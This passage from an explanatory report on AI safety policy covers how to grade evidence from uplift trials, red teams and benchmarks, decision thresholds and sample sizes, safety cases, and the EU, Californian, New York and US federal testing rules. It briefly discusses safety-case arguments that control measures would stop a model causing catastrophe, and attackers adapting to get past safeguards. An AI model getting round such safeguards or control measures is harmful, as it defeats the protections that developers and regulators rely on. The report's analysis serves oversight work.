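| Inconsistency | No other trial of the same outcome to disagree with | 0 | High |
| Indirectness | Older models, and harmless tasks in place of real harm | 2 | Low |
| Imprecision | The interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes a doubling | 1 | Very low |
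| Publication bias | Registered analysis plan and published null result | 0 | Very low |

The other evidence can't raise this rating. GRADE has no starting level for benchmarks or red teams, but they could reasonably start at low, like non-randomized studies. The benchmarks would drop to very low because they are surrogates, and the red team would too because nobody tested it on a positive control. Monitoring would drop because two months of use by a few selected users is a poor guide to public use. The overall certainty is therefore very low, which means that the evidence is too weak to show that the model is safe, not that the model is dangerous.

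The rating for risk of bias depends on the direction of the bias. Guyatt and colleagues advise against lowering the rating of a study that found no difference if its flaws would have exaggerated any difference. Any extra motivation among participants who knew they had AI would have exaggerated the uplift, so it does not lower the rating here. Widespread secret AI use in the control group would have hidden uplift and lowered the rating by one level.

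Reviewers could reasonably disagree with other parts of the table. If they took off only one level for indirectness, the rating would be low instead of very low. It would also be low if "materially" meant a tripling, because the interval doesn't reach 3. An official can't settle such disagreements with the table, but can use it to find which judgement to question.

A better study could raise the certainty rating. Repeating the trial with the new model would restore one level for indirectness. Enrolling the 460 to 775 people per group needed to rule out a doubling could also restore the level lost for imprecision, bringing the certainty to moderate. It could not reach high, because the trial would still test volunteers working with harmless materials rather than attackers.

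### What does not carry over from medicine

A drug stays the same molecule for decades, so a systematic review can combine 20 years of trials. A review of uplift trials would combine results from different models, most of them withdrawn. With each release, the older results would become less direct evidence about current models, and a regulator would have to lower the evidence rating of those results even if nobody found anything wrong with the studies.

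Attackers also adapt in a way that most diseases don't. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but someone who wants to misuse a model can read which attacks its safeguards stopped and deliberately try something else. A high rating for a safeguard can therefore become out of date even if the model never changes.

GRADE usually rates average effects, while the worst cases often matter most in AI safety. Schünemann and colleagues cite a review of compression stockings for long flights, in which none of 2,821 participants died or had a blood clot in the lungs. They note that certainty can be high in such cases if the researchers checked for the outcome properly. But the 95% upper bound on the risk is about one in 940, which may be low enough for advice about stockings but would be far too high for a catastrophe.

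Researchers can't ethically test whether a model helps someone kill people. Medicine faces the same problem with treatments for nerve agents and anthrax, because researchers can't expose volunteers to either. Under the FDA's Animal Rule, a company can instead show that such a treatment works in animals. It normally needs results from more than one species, an understanding of how the agent causes harm and how the treatment works, and an outcome in animals that clearly relates to survival or serious illness in people. A comparable rule for AI would require several different stand-ins for the harm, with an explanation of how each relates to the actual harm.

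One reproduced failure can matter more than a randomized trial, because it is enough to show that a model can fail in that way. A ranking by study design would place the failure at the bottom, as a case report.

GRADE already makes a similar exception. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. It found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000 people. Although the study had no control group, they treat it as high-certainty evidence because bowels almost never perforate on their own within the 30 days it covered. Similarly, researchers don't need a control group to show that a model wrote a particular answer, though they still need one to show that the answer helped someone.

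### The case against ranking by design

Some critics think medicine relies too much on study design. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018) that randomized trials should not automatically rank above other methods. Random assignment makes groups alike on average over many repetitions, but not necessarily in any one trial. Suppose four of ten participants have unusually steady hands and researchers split the ten at random into two groups of five. More than half the time, at least three of those four will end up in the same group.

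Deaton and Cartwright also argue that an average result from one place may not hold in another. They borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, because he has always brought it, until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken needed to understand why the farmer fed it, and more observations of the same kind would not have helped. They therefore consider a trial most useful as part of a wider effort to learn why something works.

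Defenders of GRADE can reply that it already considers much more than study design. Evidence from a randomized trial can be rated as low as "very low", as in the worked example, and evidence from a study without a control group can be rated "high". Reviewers can account for chance imbalance between small groups under imprecision, and for doubts about whether a result applies elsewhere under indirectness. With a newer tool for assessing bias, non-randomized studies can also start at "high", although Schünemann and colleagues say reviewers should generally then lower the rating by two levels because the groups may have differed from the start.

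This reply deals well with the objection about imbalance, but only partly with the one about applying results elsewhere. Officials can tell from a rating lowered for indirectness that they shouldn't rely on an old trial, but to predict what a new model will do, they also need to know why novices failed. A better model could change the result quickly if novices failed because the models gave wrong DNA sequences, but better written answers may help much less if novices failed because they handled cells badly.

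### Proposals for AI

Several groups have proposed ways to adapt medicine's evidence rankings to AI. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy*, reviewed 41 papers and set out four stages for evaluating AI used in healthcare. In the preclinical stage, developers state, preferably in public, what the system should achieve, so they can't later switch to a more convenient measure. In the exploratory stage, they test it on held-out data, then on patients from another place or time, and then on new cases as they arise. The last two stages are a definitive stage and monitoring after release.

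In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed FDA-style oversight for general-purpose models, with approval gates and the burden of proof on developers. These gates would stop a developer from going straight from benchmarks to a public launch. But a model would be out of date before its developer could complete a full sequence of trials, so the gates would work better if they limited access, as in a staged release, than if they required a fixed order of studies.

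CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI are more modest, because they set standards for reporting. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for medical trial reports. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the checklist for trial plans. The two teams surveyed 103 experts and others with a stake in the field, and kept only items supported by at least 80% of participants at a later meeting.

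Researchers who follow the checklists must report how people used the AI, what skills they needed and what errors it made. They must also name the AI's version and say whether it changed during the trial, according to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*. If uplift trials followed these rules, readers could compare the plan with the report and see whether the researchers had changed the main outcome. The rules would not make a trial larger or its task more realistic, so a poor trial could satisfy every item.

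*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises both checklists for assuming medical settings and treatments that stay the same. Its own guidelines also cover design, and regulators could use them to assess finished trials. For benchmarks, it refers readers to STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that focuses on chemical and biological threats and excludes randomized trials with people. A developer with both trial and benchmark evidence would therefore need two standards, and neither explains how to combine the results.

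In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) uses GRADE as an example of how other fields decide which evidence is credible, and argues that AI policy has no established way to reach scientific consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, take on this role, drawing on the UN's climate panel, whose authors use fixed terms for how likely or uncertain a finding is and record their disagreements. This would change who judges the evidence, but the climate panel takes years over each major report, so the process suits general questions, such as whether benchmarks predict uplift, better than decisions about single models.

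### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed them for advanced AI in 2024 and described four kinds of argument: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

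Later that year, researchers including staff at Britain's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer first lists the ways the model could cause harm, then chooses test tasks that stand in for each, and shows that the model fails those tasks. A reviewer can challenge each step separately, for example by accepting the test results but arguing that the list omits a way the model could cause harm.

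This suits mixed evidence better than a ranking, because each study supports only the claim it can test. For the model in the worked example, the developer might argue that the safeguards block dangerous requests, that monitoring catches users who get past them, and that nobody can steal the weights. Red teaming would support the first claim, planted test cases the second, and a security audit the third. The developer might not need the laboratory trial, since the argument would not depend on how much the model helps without safeguards.

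Doubts add up in a long argument. If a case depends on four claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. Backup claims can strengthen the case, but only if they don't fail for the same reason as the main ones.

The people who write a safety case also usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also review a *risk case*, which makes the strongest argument that the system is dangerous.

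GRADE could help by rating the evidence for each claim. An official who saw that a case depended on one claim with very low certainty would know to ask for another study of that claim.

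## How much evidence a decision needs, and what current rules require

Whether the evidence about a model is strong enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so an official can rate the evidence correctly and still not know whether to act on it.

### Working out the threshold from the costs

Kaur uses standard decision theory to calculate how strong the evidence needs to be. Let P be the probability that the model is unsafe, given everything the official knows. Releasing the model has an expected cost of P times the cost of an unsafe release. Holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − P times the cost of an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe release is L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, releasing is the better choice when:

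P / (1 − P) ≤ 1 / L

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe. These equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test result, so the test has to produce a likelihood ratio of at most:

1 / (L × prior odds)

In Kaur's example, L is 100 and the official starts at even odds. The likelihood ratio must then be 0.01 or less, which leaves about a 1% chance that the model is unsafe. If the acceptable harm rate is half the unsafe one, a clean test needs 915 trials when the unsafe rate is one in 100, 9,204 when it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is one in 10,000. The table applies the same formula to other priors and costs.

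| Chance the model is unsafe, before testing | L | Likelihood ratio needed | Clean trials, unsafe rate 1 in 100 | Clean trials, unsafe rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 2 | 201 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.09 | 478 | 48,156 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.01 | 915 | 92,097 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.0011 | 1,351 | 136,038 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1,829 | 184,193 |

Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials, because 915 clean trials divide the odds by 100 and about 914 more divide them by 100 again. Ruling out a harm rate 100 times lower takes about 100 times as many trials. So officials who disagree about whether L is 100 or 10,000 can still roughly agree on the size of the test if they agree on the harm rate to rule out.

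The prior matters most when it is low. An official who starts with a 1% chance that the model is unsafe needs almost no testing, because 1% is already close to the target. A developer who can persuade the official beforehand that the model is probably safe can avoid most of the testing. The official should ask what supports the low prior, especially if the only evidence is that the last model was safe.

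L also depends on the harm rate. If two models get the same amount of use and each harmful answer does the same damage, a harm rate of one in 10,000 does a hundredth of the damage of a rate of one in 100. Keeping L at 100 for both, as Kaur does, implies that each harmful answer at the lower rate is 100 times as damaging. That could be true if the rarer answers are weapons instructions and the more common ones are insults, but an official should check it before asking for 92,097 trials.

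### Who has to prove what

The formula also applies when nobody has tested the model. With L at 100, an official should hold the model back if the chance that it is unsafe is above about 1%, and release it otherwise. Laws rarely use such calculations and instead assign a *burden of proof*, which determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where unsafe means a harm rate of one in 10,000. After 520 harmless answers, the chance that the model is unsafe is still 49%. The model would stay off the market if the developer had to show that this chance was below 1%, but it would go on sale if the authority had to show that the chance was above 50%.

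Each standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. If an authority can restrict a model only when it is more likely unsafe than not, the standard implies that an unsafe release is no worse than an unnecessary delay. If the authority must be 95% sure that the model is unsafe, the standard implies that an unnecessary delay is 19 times as bad as an unsafe release. Legislators could set a 95% standard without realizing that it implies this ratio, which few people would defend for biological weapons.

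The burden of proof matters most for harms too rare to test. Even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds for a harm rarer than about one in 72,000. If the developer bears the burden, it needs evidence beyond clean tests to win approval, such as proof that its safeguards work. An authority that bears the burden can restrict the model only after someone finds a failure.

One practical reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the logs and most of the expertise. They would also have the same reason as drug companies to run large tests. The main objection is that some acceptable models will never reach the market because their developers can't afford to produce the evidence. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for more evidence only where the possible harm is severe.

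### Why a pause needs less evidence than a ban

A temporary restriction does less harm than a permanent one if it is mistaken, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do 100 units of harm, delaying an acceptable model for a month would do one, and banning it permanently would do 50. A one-month pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe is above 1%, while a permanent ban requires a chance above 33%.

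This calculation assumes that the official will know by the end of the month whether the model is unsafe. If nobody runs a test during the pause, the official will face the same decision a month later with the same evidence. A pause should therefore have an end date and a plan for the study that will show whether the model is unsafe. Frequent pauses also burden developers. Anthropic has released a model every 25 days on average this year, so pausing each one for a month would keep the company about one model behind.

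The same reasoning applies to releases. If a developer can limit access and withdraw a model quickly, an unsafe release might do only a tenth of the damage. L then falls from 100 to 10, and the number of clean trials needed at a rate of one in 100 falls from 915 to 458. Publishing the weights has the opposite effect because nobody can recall them. If publishing them made an unsafe release ten times as damaging, the number would rise to 1,372.

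A staged release can therefore rest on weaker evidence than a permanent approval requires, and the official should set the date or level of use at which the staged approval expires. Staged release works only for harms that the developer can detect and stop in time.

### What the EU Code asks for

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper from November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues reported that no standards existed for the quality of tests on general-purpose AI. They proposed that a group of independent researchers write and update such standards for the EU, including specifications for sample size and statistical power.

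The EU's Code of Practice adopted some of the same ideas eight months later. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models and requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in the main tests. The chapter divides this rigour into *internal validity* (the result is accurate for the conditions of the test), *external validity* (the result is a good guide to behaviour under other conditions) and reproducibility. Developers can show internal validity with "large enough sample sizes" and by measuring statistical significance and power. The chapter lists these only as examples and does not give a number for any of them.

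The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most kinds of risk and test. The same guidance covers outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty business days are enough for a large automated test, but half as long as the eight-week Active Site trial.

Developers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help an official understand what the test involved, but they are far too few to check the result. If 5% of a model's answers were harmful, a random sample of five would include no harmful answer 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and should whenever a decision depends on one test.

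A developer may release a model only after deciding that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, and it accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate". A simple way to apply the margin would be to base the decision on the upper bound of the harm rate instead of the observed rate, so that 520 clean answers count as 0.57% rather than zero.

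Tests must also be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. This could oblige developers to adopt better statistical methods as researchers develop them, but a developer and the AI Office could disagree about which methods qualify, and the Code contains no figure that would settle the disagreement.

The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, the AI Office can demand information, require safeguards or take a model off the market. It could therefore ask a developer for sample sizes and confidence intervals without waiting for a new Code.

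### What American rules ask for

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers must describe how they draw on national and international standards and how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law sets no minimum sample size, confidence level or testing period. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes its approach as "very light-touch".

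Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply with the law by announcing that it does almost nothing about these risks. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement.

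New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it may report that none were. The Act sets no statistical standard, so a developer could report that it found no dangerous capability without disclosing how many trials it ran.

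New York's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general might argue that "no dangerous capability found" is misleading if the test was too small to find one. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer could reply that everyone in the industry runs tests of that size.

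The New York law's definition of catastrophic risk affects how researchers should design uplift trials. It excludes information a model outputs if the same information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous information by showing that a rival's model also provides it. In a trial that applies this definition, the control group would be people with internet access but no AI, rather than people with an older model.

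New York's financial regulator will administer the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking power as broad. The regulator may be able to require sample sizes in the published summaries without a new law. Both states ask developers to explain how they use recognised standards, so a finished NIST standard on statistics could also influence practice without a new law.

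Illinois goes further on checking by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check whether a developer did what it promised, but they need a standard to judge whether a test was large enough. A developer that has promised only to "test for biological risks" could pass an audit with a test of any size.

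The federal government has a voluntary framework based on an executive order of 2 June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that officials had completed it by the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

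The government has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it sets a sample size or error rate. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them. But the government could publish the number of tasks, the allowed error rates and how it handles uncertainty without revealing the questions.

| Rule | Sample size and statistical power | Validity and reproducibility | Time for testing |
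|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Mentioned as examples, without numbers | Required, with examples of how to show them | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| California's SB 53 | No standard | No standard | No minimum |
| New York's RAISE Act | No standard | No standard | No minimum |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Unpublished | Up to 30 days of access |

The two periods in the last column are about equally long, but the EU period is a suggested minimum and the US period is a maximum. None of the published rules in the table sets a minimum number of clean trials for releasing a model, or a minimum size for an uplift trial before "no significant difference" counts as reassuring.

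### What developers should report

Proposed reporting standards could fill part of this gap. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to produce *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it report the number of questions and test runs, the uncertainty in the score and the exact version of the model. They also state which results would have shown that the model had, or lacked, a dangerous capability, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

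The checklist also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can give them to an outside body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a weak test clearly.

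To produce Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues use software that collects results and test descriptions organisations have already published, then flags missing information and conflicting scores. Developers don't have to fill in another form, and a regulator can compare thousands of results at once. But anything the published documents leave out, such as when the developer chose its pass mark, needs a separate record.

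Kaur's template has 22 fields for reporting red-team tests that find nothing. It covers most of the quantities a regulator would need to weigh such a result, including what counts as one trial, how closely related the prompts are, and how often the same procedure succeeds against a positive control. It also includes L and the prior odds, so readers who disagree with the developer's assumptions can redo the calculation. If a harm may be too rare to test, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

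| Standard | Covers | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | States which results would have changed the conclusion | Does not ask how far test questions overlap |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results of all kinds | Compares many models without extra work for developers | Misses decisions that developers never published |
| Kaur's template | Red-team tests with no harmful answers | Shows how much a clean result should change an official's view | Needs success rates that few developers have measured |

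Developers already hold the counts that Kaur's template requires. Kaur argues that they hold the rest of the required data too, but they lack the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, which take many separate campaigns to measure. A regulator could require the counts immediately and phase in the success rates. STREAM would be the better choice for a biology benchmark, and Kaur's template would be better for a claim that a red team found nothing.

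Published reports fall far short of all these standards. Reuel and colleagues used software to score the documentation for 635 benchmarks and found that the typical one supplied only 10.7% of the information they looked for. The software may miss details in long documents, and a poorly documented test can still be sound. But the low score is consistent with the gaps Kaur found in developers' own documents.

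### Preregistration and independent testers

A complete report can still mislead if the developer chose what to report after seeing the results. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of requests has an 8% chance of giving none in a test of 250 prompts. If the developer runs five such tests and publishes only the best one, the chance that the published test shows no harmful answers rises to 34%.

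*Preregistration* prevents this by having the developer record its plan before the test. Kaur wants the plan to list the kinds of harm, the smallest harm rate the test should detect, the method for choosing prompts and the rule for deciding whether to release the model. Anyone can then compare the plan with the report. If the prompts are sensitive, the developer could file a sealed plan with the regulator instead of publishing it.

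Red teams can preregister the number of campaigns, the hours for each, the definition of a harmful answer and the result that would block release, even though they work by changing their approach. They don't need to preregister a claim that the model can give a harmful answer, because other people can check a working example however the team found it.

Independent testing addresses a different problem, that developers profit from a favourable result. McCaslin and colleagues point to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. For most new models, the EU Code requires outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money or management. A developer can go without them if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

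Independence also matters when the tester is a government. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the US framework because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the work, since they don't depend on money from AI developers. This would take extra time and staff, but because the test is classified, no other outsiders can catch its mistakes.

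An independent evaluator with three days and a single connection to the model may still produce weaker evidence than the developer's own staff. Kaur therefore suggests that independent evaluators focus on whether a test's design can support the claim. They could review a preregistered plan weeks before the model is ready, and reject a 250-prompt test of a one-in-10,000 harm before anyone runs it.

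### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Better reporting will take time, and officials have to decide what to do until then. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma", and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the same choice.

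Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should follow the best available evidence and help produce more of it. They favour incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure, monitoring models afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. They do not ask governments to wait for randomized trials. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues counts simulations, historical cases and adversarial testing as evidence, because the science of testing AI is still immature.

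Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this general approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence should guide policy, but warn that a high standard of evidence favours whoever benefits from delay. Tobacco companies used calls for more research to put off regulation for decades. AI companies control access to their models and can choose which risks to study. Harms that have already happened are also easier to document than new ones. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to uncover risks.

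The best reply for the evidence-based side is that early rules can quickly become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. A law restricting models that beat experts on biology benchmarks would have applied to the models in Active Site's trial, even though the trial found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory.

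Casper and colleagues could answer that the same trial shows the danger of waiting, since its results were inconclusive and appeared after developers had moved on to newer models. A government that acts only on strong evidence will never act if that evidence always arrives after the model has been replaced. Waiting for the strongest evidence of a catastrophic risk would mean waiting until the catastrophe happened.

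The cost formula helps show where the two sides disagree. Requiring a developer to publish its sample sizes is a small burden if the model turns out to be safe, so even a small chance of serious harm justifies it. Both sides support such rules, and Casper and colleagues are right that governments shouldn't wait for proof of harm before adopting them. A mistaken permanent ban would do much more harm, so it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for one. They disagree about measures in between, such as delaying a release for several months, where people can differ in good faith about both L and the prior.

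SB 53 is an attempt to start with the cheap measures. Ziosi and co-authors describe it as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. But a summary that omits the number of trials is of little use to later policymakers. If California and New York required developers to publish how many independent trials they ran, how many harmful answers they found and which model snapshot they tested, outsiders could at least calculate an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers.
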